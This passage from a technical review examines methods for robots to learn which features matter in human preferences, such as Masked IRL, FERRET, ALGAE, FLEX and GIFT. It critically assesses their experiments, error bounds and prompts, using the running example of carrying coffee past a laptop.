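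To measure regret, Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to pick the best trajectory from a recorded test set. This is an easier test than letting a planner search through everything the arm could do. The spinning arm from Tien and colleagues' experiments would never have appeared in the test set, because no expert would have demonstrated it.

Masked IRL also can't identify a reason that depends on information missing from the state. The state's 19 numbers don't record whether the mug is full, and they can't represent a phone. "Stay away from the laptop" was one of the true preferences in these experiments, so a network that learned to avoid laptops was correct. But if someone really cared about liquids and electronics, no set of marks on those 19 numbers would express the right rule.

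### Giving a reason with each choice

A similar penalty works for comparisons. In the cube experiments described earlier, Hwang and colleagues (a different Hwang) attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each choice. A language encoder turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward network turns each trajectory into another vector. The method splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along ψ and a remainder. The network is trained so that the first part predicts the person's choice, and one version also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder. Colour should then end up in the remainder, where it can't explain the choice.

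A single network was trained on both picking and placing, using numerical descriptions of the scene. After the colours were swapped, its accuracy for picking was 60.0% without reasons and 82.0% with them. The gain depended largely on how the network used the reasons, because a simpler method that only trained it to predict which trajectory better fitted the reason reached 62.0%.

People wouldn't need to explain every choice. Accuracy was 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, and it rose to 86.7% when the researchers replaced the single wording with 16 paraphrases. However, a program supplied all the reasons, and they were always true. Real people sometimes give a reason that isn't the one they acted on, and the experiment didn't test that case.

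### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Someone who dislikes a robot's path over a laptop would normally correct it by pulling the arm away. But the pull also takes the arm farther from everything beside the laptop, lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture, and the person could have wanted any of these. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) presents FERRET, a method in which the person moves objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. Since the motion hasn't changed, the reason for the correction must involve the object that moved.

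The person gives these corrections as feature traces, which start where the problem is worst and move gradually to where it disappears. A network learns to output values that decrease along each trace. A trace might begin above the laptop and end at the edge of the table if the person moves the arm. If the person edits the scene instead, the program replays the arm's path while the laptop slides out from under it. Ngui and colleagues collect the traces in extended reality, where a virtual arm can start in a dangerous position without breaking anything.

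They tried several network architectures. The "relational" one receives precomputed information about each object, including its position relative to the gripper, its distance from the gripper, its type, and attributes such as whether it is open or fragile. It scores the objects separately, then combines the scores so that the highest counts most. Because it uses relative positions, moving the laptop left has the same effect on the network as moving the gripper right. Two graph architectures have to learn the relations between objects instead of receiving them as input.

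In the main test, a cup stood beside the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. When trained on traces made by moving the robot, none of the networks isolated the laptop, and all learned to avoid the area around both objects' starting positions. With scene edits that moved the laptop away, the relational network learned something close to the true feature. The graph networks marked too wide an area as dangerous, and FERL, the older method that FERRET extends, never linked the danger to the laptop.

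This result supports the idea behind scene edits, but the test was small. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, ran each condition with five random seeds, and left a user study for future work. They knew which edit would separate the two objects, and an ordinary user might not choose that edit. The result also depended on hand-written descriptions of the objects, since only the relational network succeeded.

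A scene edit can show which object matters without showing why. At the original coffee tables, sliding the laptop out of the way changes the direct path's features from (5, 5) to (0, 0). Because both counts fall together, the edit doesn't show how to divide the weight between them. If the person instead swaps the full cup for an empty one and then accepts the direct path, the robot can rule out all three wrong rewards, just as it did from the earlier empty-cup demonstration.

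Ngui and colleagues' system allows swaps like this, but they tested a cup's condition differently. They gave the networks open-cup robot traces and closed-cup traces labelled "no preference". The graph networks had almost no error for the closed cup, so they may be better at learning that an object's condition matters, though they were worse at isolating the laptop.

### Asking a language model what is missing

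All of these methods need extra input from the person. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried to use demonstrations alone. Its method, ALGAE, starts with an incomplete list of features and plans the best trajectory it can. GPT-4o compares this trajectory with the person's demonstration, names the one feature most likely to explain the difference, and writes code to calculate it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then sets the features' weights. The cycle repeats until the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

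Comparing the robot's path with the person's narrows down what might matter. A language model given only a description of the task might list every object in the room. If its input also shows that the robot went over the laptop and the person went around it, the laptop is an obvious candidate.

They tested four preferences on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The table shows how well the arm did after they moved the relevant object, from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best. In the second column, the language model wrote both the features and their weights without a demonstration. In the third, a network learned directly from the arm's 97-number state.

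| Preference | ALGAE | Language model alone | Raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Stay near the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Avoid the person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The raw-state rewards were hardly better than chance, which shows that a few demonstrations leave much undetermined when the learner has no guidance about features. ALGAE had a large advantage for the laptop but none for the person. It also outperformed the language model alone on a real four-legged robot with an arm, where clutter led the language model to include the distance to every object in the scene.

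The laptop result is less relevant to the coffee problem than it looks. The correct feature was the distance to the laptop, and the prompt listed only a person and a laptop as objects. The demonstration and the robot's mistake would have looked the same if the person had been worried about liquids near electronics. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the language model correctly predicts what the person wants. They also decided when to stop adding features by using the true ones, which a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have.

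ALGAE never removes a feature, and each unnecessary feature gives the learner another way to explain the demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) compares ALGAE with FLEX, in which a language model uses a person's spoken-style correction to add, broaden or remove a feature. In a small grid world, both methods scored 1.00 when the robot only needed to add a feature. When it also had to remove one, FLEX still scored 1.00 but ALGAE scored 0.59. On a simulated arm, ALGAE's results got worse over five successive corrections as irrelevant features accumulated.

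The researchers designed these scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so they can't show how often robots need to remove features in practice. The study also had 12 people type their own corrections, although the researchers told them which preference to teach. The participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent.

### Features that matter only sometimes

The robot should keep the cup away from the laptop when the cup is full but can ignore the laptop when it is empty. A single weight on the distance to the laptop can't express this. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, handle it by learning a "calibrated" version of each feature:

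$$\varphi_i'(s) = f_i(\varphi_i(s),\, s), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i w_i\, \varphi_i'(s)$$

Here φᵢ is an ordinary feature, such as the distance to the stove, and fᵢ is a small network that adjusts it according to the rest of the state. When the stove is off, fᵢ should give every distance the same value. The weights wᵢ still show how much the person cares about each feature overall.

The robot learns fᵢ by asking about one feature at a time. It shows the person two states and asks, for instance, which one better respects the distance to the laptop, or whether they are equal. If an empty cup and a full cup are equally close to the laptop, the person will choose the empty one. An ordinary comparison would ask which state is better overall, so the answer might depend on the stove or the angle of the cup.

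In simulation, the robot first asked 100 questions about each feature it needed to adjust, then learned new rewards from a few ordinary comparisons. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared this method with networks that started with the same number of questions, all about overall preferences. After five comparisons, their method predicted preferences more accurately in every test, by 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points. The gap was largest, 80.2% against 65.3%, in a task where only the distance to the stove depended on context.

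The claimed tenfold reduction in preference questions doesn't count the initial 100 questions per feature. Leaving them out is reasonable if the robot reuses the features for many tasks, since a hot stove is hot whatever the robot is carrying. In the tests with a single context-dependent feature, the method also had the advantage that this feature was identified in advance, so all 100 questions could be about it.

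Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They viewed the learned features as coloured maps on a screen and rated how well each matched their preference, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the unadjusted feature, 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. About 50 questions were enough for most of the improvement, though the participants never saw a robot act on the features.

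In simulation, some calibrated features still varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, although the method was designed to learn that distance doesn't matter in those cases. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random questions that missed important parts of the state space. A robot with this fault might still detour around the laptop when carrying an empty cup. The method also needs someone to supply sensible starting features. Adjusting the distance to the laptop for the fullness of the cup can fix the empty-cup mistake, but it won't make the robot avoid a phone if no one supplied a feature for phones.

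### The person's effort and the cost of a mistake

These methods shift the work of separating correlated features in different ways, and each has its own way of going wrong.

| Method | What the person does | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Masked IRL | Demonstrates and gives an instruction | The reward ignores something relevant, unless demonstrations contradict the mark |
| FERRET | Moves or changes objects while the robot's path stays fixed | The robot learns to avoid an object that didn't matter |
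| ALGAE | Demonstrates only | An irrelevant feature enters the reward and stays there |
| Calibrated features | Answers dozens of questions about each feature, then some comparisons | A feature matters in the wrong situations |

ALGAE requires the least input from the person but relies most on the language model's inference. FERRET uses no language model, but it assumes that only the edited object can explain the correction, so a careless edit is hard to recognise. If someone pushes the cup aside to get a better view of the laptop, the network will attribute the correction to the cup.

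A language model's guess is most reliable for preferences that nearly everyone shares. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study, six of the 12 participants described the same general preference about sharp utensils, and seven did so about the stove, but the others added their own conditions. One wanted the robot to stay away from a hot stove unless it was holding a spatula. Demonstrations without a spatula would not reveal this exception, and a language model would be unlikely to suggest it.

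Asking the person only when the language model is uncertain could save them effort. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, did this for robots that learn policies rather than rewards. When two demonstrations differ in a way the instruction doesn't explain, the language model lists possible reasons and gives each a probability. The robot asks the person if the probabilities are spread out. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the person wanting to avoid electronics, the robot doesn't ask, so it won't catch a confident wrong guess about someone with an unusual reason.

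In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot bases its questions on the demonstrations instead. A feature that people control carefully should vary little from one demonstration to the next, so the robot looks for features that vary widely, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the true reward better than asking at random. But in the demonstrations from the original coffee tables, the person always keeps the full cup away from the laptop, so the features "near a laptop" and "liquid near electronics" both stay at zero. Because neither varies, the robot would have no reason to ask about them.

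## Robot experiments that carry a reward to new objects by inferred intent

The robot could also keep the reward it learned at the original coffee tables and change how it describes a new scene. If it treats a phone as a laptop, it will carry the full cup around the phone under the old reward, without more demonstrations or retraining. It is hard to decide which new objects should stand in for which old ones. GIFT (Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards), the method from Amin and colleagues, uses a language model to guess why the person acted as they did, then matches the objects based on that guess.

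### Replacing new objects with familiar ones

First, a person demonstrates a task with a few objects, and standard maximum-entropy IRL fits a reward R_θ, a weighted sum of features such as the gripper's distance from each object. The weights θ stay fixed after this training.

GIFT then compares the demonstrations, D_H, with reference trajectories, D_¬H, which are the robot's default paths in the same scenes. A program writes both out as text, listing the value of each feature at successive moments and describing what it measures. GPT-4o reads the two lists and states a reason for the difference:

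$$\hat\omega = J(\mathcal{D}_H, \mathcal{D}_{\neg H})$$

J is the language model with its prompt, and ω̂ is the inferred intent, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".

To apply the intent, GIFT needs to know how similar a training state s is to a new state s′ for someone with that intent. Amin and colleagues write this as K(s, s′ | ω̂), a number from 0 to 1. The state mapping f replaces each new state with the most similar training state:

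$$f_{\hat\omega}(s') = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}^{\text{train}}} K(s, s' \mid \hat\omega)$$

The program gives GPT-4o the names of the training objects and the new objects. For each new object, GPT-4o either names a training object that has the same role under the intent or answers "distractor", so K is always 1 or 0. This is simpler than the search through all the training states that the formula suggests. The program then relabels the objects accordingly and leaves continuous quantities, such as the arm's pose, unchanged.

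The old reward then scores the relabelled trajectory, and the robot plans with that score:

$$\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R_\theta\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big)$$

### Clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber

In an example with invented weights, a robot has learned from demonstrations that putting a paintbrush in the bag earns 3 points and carrying anything to the bag loses 1 point for effort. Packing the paintbrush scores 2, packing anything else scores −1, and doing nothing scores 0.

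A new tabletop holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The reward has no feature for any of them, so without a mapping each one scores −1 and the robot packs nothing. The table shows their scores under four different mappings.

| Object packed | By appearance | By name | "Pack art supplies" | "Set aside painting supplies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling clay | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
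| Toothbrush | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Dish scrubber | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The scrubber looks like a paintbrush and the word "toothbrush" sounds like "paintbrush", so a robot that matches objects by appearance or name packs the wrong thing. Under "pack art supplies", the clay replaces the paintbrush and scores 2. Under "set aside painting supplies", all three objects are distractors and the robot leaves them on the table, though it would still pack a set of watercolours. The reward is the same in all four columns.

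Relabelling also helps at the coffee tables, even if the robot has the wrong weights. Once the phone counts as a laptop, the direct path past it has features (5, 5), just as in training. All four sets of weights considered earlier give that path a reward of −5 and the detour −2, so even a robot that learned "avoid laptops" takes the detour. GIFT doesn't determine how to split the weight between the two features, but after its relabelling the split doesn't affect which path the robot takes.

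An empty cup is harder to handle because GPT-4o can mark it as a distractor only if the list of objects says that it's empty. If the list just says "cup", the empty cup matches the training cup and the robot makes a pointless detour around the laptop. Marking the cup as a distractor also has an effect only if the reward depends on the cup's distance from the laptop, rather than the gripper's.

### Four simulated tasks

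Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with a simulated robot arm. The tasks used more than 50 objects in total, and each task had different objects for training and testing.

| Task | What the simulated person wanted | Gain in win rate over the next-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Place a mug | Keep fluids away from water-sensitive objects | 7% |
| Sweep up a spill | Sweep paper items away from the spill | 7% |
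| Pack a backpack | Pack art supplies | 20% |
| Fill a drawer | Store valuables | 20% |

The win rate is the share of trajectory pairs in which the relabelled reward gives a higher score to the trajectory the person would prefer, with a tie counting as half. The researchers used 250 trajectories per scene, with random start points, goals, objects and placements, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

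All the methods used the same learned reward and differed only in how they matched objects. One compared pictures using DINO, an image network. The researchers generated three pictures of each object with Stable Diffusion and averaged DINO's output over them to reduce the effect of quirks in any single picture. Another method compared text descriptions using BERT, a language network from 2018. A third gave GPT-4o the two lists of objects to match, but no intent.

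GIFT had the highest win rate on every task, and that consistency is more convincing than any single figure. But the number of trajectories overstates the evidence. GIFT uses one mapping for each object, so if it maps the toothbrush wrongly, it scores every trajectory involving the toothbrush wrongly. The most important sample is the few dozen objects, which the researchers chose themselves.

Amin and colleagues ran the matching step ten times and took the most common answer, so the reported mappings are also more reliable than a single answer from GPT-4o would be. Voting reduces random errors. If GPT-4o maps an object correctly 70% of the time, a vote of ten is right about 90% of the time (breaking ties at random). But voting makes a persistent misunderstanding worse. If GPT-4o is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 27% of the time.

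Before these tests, the researchers checked whether the inferred intents were reasonable. They gave GPT-4o three pairs of demonstrations and reference trajectories and measured how similar its answer was to the true intent, repeating this ten times for each task. The answers were always closer to the true intent than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects". That is a weak baseline, and similar sentences can still lead to different behaviour. For example, "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" are nearly the same sentence, but only the first includes clay.

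### Objects chosen to confuse

For the backpack and the drawer, Amin and colleagues added objects that should mislead at least one of the methods. Some, such as the toothbrush, had names similar to that of a training object. Some looked like a training object, as a broomstick looks like a paintbrush. Others could be grouped in more than one way. For example, a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver could be two art supplies and a tool, or two metal objects and a wooden one.

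The researchers counted false positives, where a method substituted an irrelevant object for a training object, and false negatives, where it treated a relevant object as a distractor. On these confusing objects, GIFT made fewer errors of both kinds than matching by pictures or text did.

The picture and text methods need a threshold for how similar two objects must be to count as a match. Amin and colleagues also tried the threshold that worked best on the test objects, which nobody could know in advance, but the methods still failed. Suppose the toothbrush has a similarity of 0.8 to the paintbrush and the clay has 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the toothbrush and rejects the clay. Lowering it to 0.2 accepts both, and raising it to 0.9 rejects both. No threshold accepts only the clay, which is the correct match, because the toothbrush has the higher similarity.

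(For the drawer, the paper contradicts itself about whether a paper ring comes out close to a diamond ring on these measures, so that example is best left aside.)

Without an intent, GPT-4o mostly made the opposite mistake, marking too many relevant objects as distractors. Amin and colleagues conclude that it couldn't identify which objects mattered. That's probably true, but this version lacked the demonstrations as well as the intent. Their published prompts gave it only the names of the objects, so it had no information about whether the person had packed the paintbrush or the snacks.

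A fairer comparison would be to tell GPT-4o that the person packed the paintbrush and left the snacks, then ask it to match the new objects directly. If this worked as well as GIFT, the benefit would come from the information in the demonstrations, and stating an intent would be unnecessary. The prompt for the version without an intent is also confusing. It begins with an instruction to ignore any later mention of motivations, followed by a request for a mapping based on the motivations "provided above". It also makes "distractor" the default answer when no match is strong, which could account for some of the false negatives.

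### One choice among four on a real arm

The researchers recreated the backpack and drawer tasks with a real robot arm and inferred the intents from demonstrations on that arm. For each task, they had trajectories the arm could carry out, each moving a different new object. They repeatedly sampled sets of four trajectories and converted their rewards into probabilities with the maximum-entropy formula. With the invented scores from the clay example and a salt shaker as the fourth object, the clay would get a probability of 87%.

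The project website of Amin and colleagues shows which object each method chose.

| Method | Art supplies for the backpack | Valuables for the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Modelling clay | iPhone |
| Pictures (DINO) | Dish scrubber | Paper ring |
| Text (BERT) | Toothbrush | Digital clock |
| GPT-4o without an intent | Salt shaker | Hand sanitiser |

GIFT chose correctly both times, but a robot choosing at random would do so one time in 16. The wrong choices look like the mistakes seen in simulation. The salt shaker and hand sanitiser are stranger choices, and may have been picked only because GPT-4o marked everything as a distractor and the scores were nearly equal.

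The website also shows the robot acting on other intents. When the person wants reading material packed, it takes a notebook and ignores an art supply. When the person wants electronics stored, it picks a headset over a valuable bracelet. A fixed measure of similarity couldn't produce both drawer results, since the bracelet would have to be both similar and dissimilar to the training object.

This test shows that GPT-4o can extract a usable intent from recordings of a real arm. It provides little evidence about planning, because the arm chose from four prepared trajectories. The simulated tests also compared trajectories that the researchers had generated. GIFT passes the arm's motion to the old reward unchanged, so if that reward overvalues some odd movement, as with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments, a planner could still exploit it.

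### What the error bound covers

Replacing one object with another could distort the reward badly, so Amin and colleagues prove a limit on how much the score can change. They assume that the learned reward never changes faster than the similarity measure allows:

$$|R_\theta(s) - R_\theta(s')| \le L\,\big(1 - K(s, s' \mid \hat\omega)\big)$$

L is a constant. If two states are very similar under the intent, the learned reward must give them nearly equal scores. Adding this up over a trajectory gives

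$$|\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) - R_\theta(\xi')| \le L \sum_t \big(1 - K(f_{\hat\omega}(s'_t), s'_t \mid \hat\omega)\big)$$

The second term on the left, R_θ(ξ′), is the learned reward's score for the new trajectory without relabelling. Amin and colleagues introduced GIFT because they expect these raw scores to be arbitrary for new objects, so proving that the relabelled score stays close to the raw one does not guarantee that it is close to what the person wants.

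With the yes-or-no version of K, the assumption also rules out the cases where GIFT is useful. The clay matches the paintbrush, so K is 1, and under the assumption the learned reward must already give them the same score. The robot would then pack the clay without GIFT. The assumption is false in the worked example, because the raw score is −1 and the relabelled score is 2, and the bound doesn't allow any gap between them.

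Amin and colleagues say that a continuous similarity measure could satisfy the assumption, but that the bound gives only some intuition for the yes-or-no version. If K is 0.9 for the clay and the paintbrush, L must be at least 30 to allow a gap of 3. With L that large, the bound is almost uninformative for any object that is only a moderately good match.

A more useful bound would involve the true reward, R*. Adding and subtracting R*(f(ξ′)) gives

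$$|\tilde R(\xi') - R^*(\xi')| \le |R_\theta(f(\xi')) - R^*(f(\xi'))| + |R^*(f(\xi')) - R^*(\xi')|$$

The first term on the right is the learned reward's error on a trajectory with familiar objects, which better training can reduce. The second is how much the person's own preference changes when one object replaces the other. If the person wanted only painting supplies and GPT-4o inferred art supplies, the true reward is −1 for packing the clay and 2 for packing the paintbrush, so this term is 3. More training with paintbrushes wouldn't reduce it. Bounding it would require showing that the language model had inferred the person's intent correctly.

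### How much the prompt supplies

Part of GIFT's generalisation comes from how Amin and colleagues instruct GPT-4o. They tell it not to name particular objects but to "focus on their categories". One of their examples replaces "scalpels near peaches" with "sharp objects near fruit". They also rule out explanations about movement, such as a wish to minimise distance. In a second prompt, they ask for a short question that sums up what the relevant objects have in common, such as "is this a fruit?"

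A robot with these instructions will tend to infer "keep liquids away from electronics" rather than "keep coffee off this laptop", whatever the person meant. The prompt also has a slot for a task description, but the published template doesn't show what was entered there. A sentence there about packing for a class would narrow the possibilities considerably.

GIFT's instructions call for a category but don't specify which one, so GPT-4o still had to infer from the demonstrations whether the person was packing art supplies or reading material. It did this well enough for the mapping to work. The assumption that people have a category in mind is also often correct. Every designer of a learning system builds in some assumption of this kind, and GIFT's is at least easy to read.

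But in all four tasks, the true intent was a category of objects. None of the simulated people wanted only one particular ring in the drawer, or cared about how the arm moved. The experiments therefore don't test how GIFT would handle such a person, and the instructions would probably make it generalise too far.

### One demonstration, several intents

Even when the person has a category in mind, a single demonstration usually fits several. The overview diagram in *GIFT Test Time Reward Generalization from Human Intent*, a version of the paper on the project's website, lists possible reasons for packing paintbrushes and leaving snacks. The person might want to pack art supplies, move objects, or pack flat things.

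The next table shows how the probabilities of four possible intents change over two demonstrations under Bayes' rule. The starting probabilities are invented, and for simplicity, each intent either fits a demonstration completely or not at all.

| Possible intent | At the start | After the person packs a paintbrush | After they also pack a sketchbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack art supplies | 50% | 56% | 71% |
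| Pack painting supplies | 20% | 22% | 0% |
| Pack school supplies | 20% | 22% | 29% |
| Take the shortest path | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing the demonstration with the reference trajectory rules out the explanation that the person wanted the shortest path, since that was the robot's default and the person did something else. The other three explanations account for the difference equally well, so their relative probabilities don't change. The ambiguity that was in the reward's weights is now in the language model's prior expectations about people.

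That may be a better place for it, since a language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people pack for art classes. A varied second demonstration also helps, as with the sketchbook in the table.

The mapping step may also make the result harder to interpret. GPT-4o is told to give three motivations in order of likelihood, and judging by the published prompts, all three go to the matching step. If the list includes both "pack art supplies" and "pack flat things", it isn't clear whether a magazine should count as a match.

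GIFT has no way to mark an object as uncertain, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It must either match each object or label it a distractor, which means that the object doesn't matter. This default is fairly safe for the backpack, since an unfamiliar object stays on the table, but it is unsafe for the mug. If GPT-4o doesn't recognise that water would damage a hearing aid, the robot carries the coffee over it.

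### Asking when the difference matters

The natural remedy is to ask the person, and a method from before GIFT shows how to decide when. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, studied a robot that puts groceries in a fridge after seeing two demonstrations. A language model proposes several preferences θ₁, …, θ_N that all fit the demonstrations, and a planner makes the best plan for each. The robot stops asking questions once some plan ξ satisfies

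$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\theta_i)\,\Big[\max_{\xi''} R(\xi'', \theta_i) - R(\xi, \theta_i)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

The bracketed term is how much worse ξ is than the best available plan for someone with preference θ_i, and ε is the loss the robot is allowed.

Suppose a robot assigns 60% probability to the intent "art supplies" and 40% to "painting supplies", and the right decision is worth 1 point. With clay on the table, packing it has an expected loss of 0.4 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.6. Both are large, so the robot should ask. With watercolours on the table, packing them is right under both intents, so the expected loss is zero and the robot doesn't need to ask, even though it is just as uncertain about the intent.

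The robot asks yes-or-no questions, choosing the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. In this example, "Should I pack the clay?" would resolve the uncertainty, while "Should I pack the brushes?" would be useless because the answer is yes either way.

On 100 test cases, APRICOT identified the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. It was more accurate than the other methods tested and asked fewer questions. Fridge preferences can have several parts, so they're harder to identify than "pack art supplies", and the simulated user was itself a language model. Still, the method was wrong in 42% of cases even though it could ask questions. Wang and colleagues also assume that the true preference is on the language model's list. If it isn't, the robot gives it a probability of zero, and no answer can raise that.

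In their 2024 work on language-guided abstraction, Peng and colleagues had twelve participants describe personal preferences, such as a favourite food. Robots that asked about these preferences performed better than robots that relied on the language model's best guess. The closest competitor was a version that didn't consider hidden preferences, so the guesses seem to have helped little with personal tastes. The same work includes an early real-world success for inferred intent, although the robot learned a policy rather than a reward. A person steered a four-legged robot around a drill on the floor and straight across a shirt. The robot then avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, neither of which it had seen in training.

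People can also volunteer the reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, which introduces FLEX, comes from the same laboratory as GIFT and argues that language is a better guide than demonstrations to which features matter. When someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX infers the intent and widens the laptop feature to cover all electronics. This changes what the reward measures, whereas GIFT keeps the reward fixed and represents the phone as a laptop.

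In the grid-world scenario where the robot only had to widen a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 out of 1. A language model asked to rewrite the whole feature list at once scored 0.72, and ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 0.59. FLEX's 0.91 was its lowest score in seven scenarios, so choosing how far to generalise may be the hardest of its three operations. In another task, a simulated arm had to carry a full cup of coffee past a laptop and later a phone, with a wooden bowl as a distraction. Across this and two similar tasks, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections on average.

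FLEX has the same weakness as GIFT when it fills in the rest of a category. Its designers acknowledge that a language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. For example, someone who types "my laptop" might mean only that laptop.

### From object names to real rooms

GIFT received its objects as names, which sometimes included the property that mattered. "Diamond ring" and "paper ring" indicate which ring is valuable, and "tablet with stylus" suggests drawing in a way that "tablet" doesn't. A robot in a bedroom has only a camera image of something small and shiny. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy descriptions could cause failures they haven't explored. In the experiments with the four-legged robot, most failures occurred because the vision system found the object but described it badly.

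The person's preferences among trajectories were also simulated, with a formula, so nobody has yet measured whether GIFT's choices match those of the people who gave the demonstrations.

The comparison methods, DINO (2021) and BERT (2018), are also old. A newer network that represents images and text together might place clay nearer to a paintbrush, but it would still need some way to switch between grouping objects as art supplies and grouping them as painting supplies. Better embeddings would therefore probably narrow GIFT's lead without removing the reason for that lead. GPT-4o is old as well, and a newer model would probably make fewer poor matches.

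### Related attempts in 2026

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of GIFT. The public repository from Amin and colleagues contains code for the project's website, not the experiments, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to rebuild them from the paper and its prompts. The FLEX paper cites GIFT but compares FLEX only with ALGAE and two simpler alternatives.

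The closest competing evidence comes from research on tidying. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) compared ways of predicting where a person would put things, using a benchmark with 72 users. The results bear on whether summarizing someone's habits in words helps.

| Method | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model infers a rule from one earlier arrangement | 0.44 |
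| Language model writes one description of the preference from the person's history | 0.53 |
| Language model uses the history and the current scene | 0.59 |
| Small model trained only on that person's arrangements | 0.59 |
| Small model, with the language model for uncertain cases | 0.61 |

A single written description did worse than a tiny model with no common sense. Habits such as keeping mugs beside the kettle may be too detailed to capture in a sentence. But the tiny model learns each object from scratch, so it has learned nothing about objects missing from the person's history, which are the ones GIFT is meant to handle.

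Collin and Ayub also tested whether a robot can recognise when to leave an object alone. On a second, synthetic benchmark, the language model had the option to leave objects unplaced but correctly did so 22% of the time, compared with 56% for the small model. The language model was better at choosing a place for the objects that needed one (30% against 17%). In GIFT's tests, by contrast, GPT-4o without an intent acted too rarely, so whether a language model acts too often or too rarely may depend largely on the prompt and the task. The percentages may not reflect how real people tidy, because another language model invented the synthetic users, who were deliberately unusual, and the researchers discarded 60% of the unplaced objects at random to balance the data.

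Other groups now use inferred intent to train policies. Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Act with Intent*, used a vision-language model to label short segments of demonstrations with their purpose. They then trained a robot policy to reproduce the model's internal representation of that purpose before choosing an action. Average success on real tasks rose from 62.0% to 68.7%. On a simulated benchmark it rose from 64.3% to 84.7%, but most of that gain came from one task, where success rose from 36% to 96%. The other three tasks improved by between 4 and 12 percentage points. A control that predicted future states instead of purposes reached 68.0%, so the inferred purpose contributed to the gain.

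Intent has a narrower meaning in that study, where the model explains how the robot's next few movements serve an instruction it already has. *HINT* (2026) also begins with an instruction but addresses a more basic problem. Robot policies often overlook changes in the wording and rely on visual patterns learned in training. Its method identifies the object the person means at each stage of the task and keeps that object marked in the robot's view. This substantially improved target selection in three long tasks, including new combinations of familiar elements. In both studies a person has told the robot what to do, so neither tests whether a robot can infer from an unexplained detour that the coffee should stay away from the phone.
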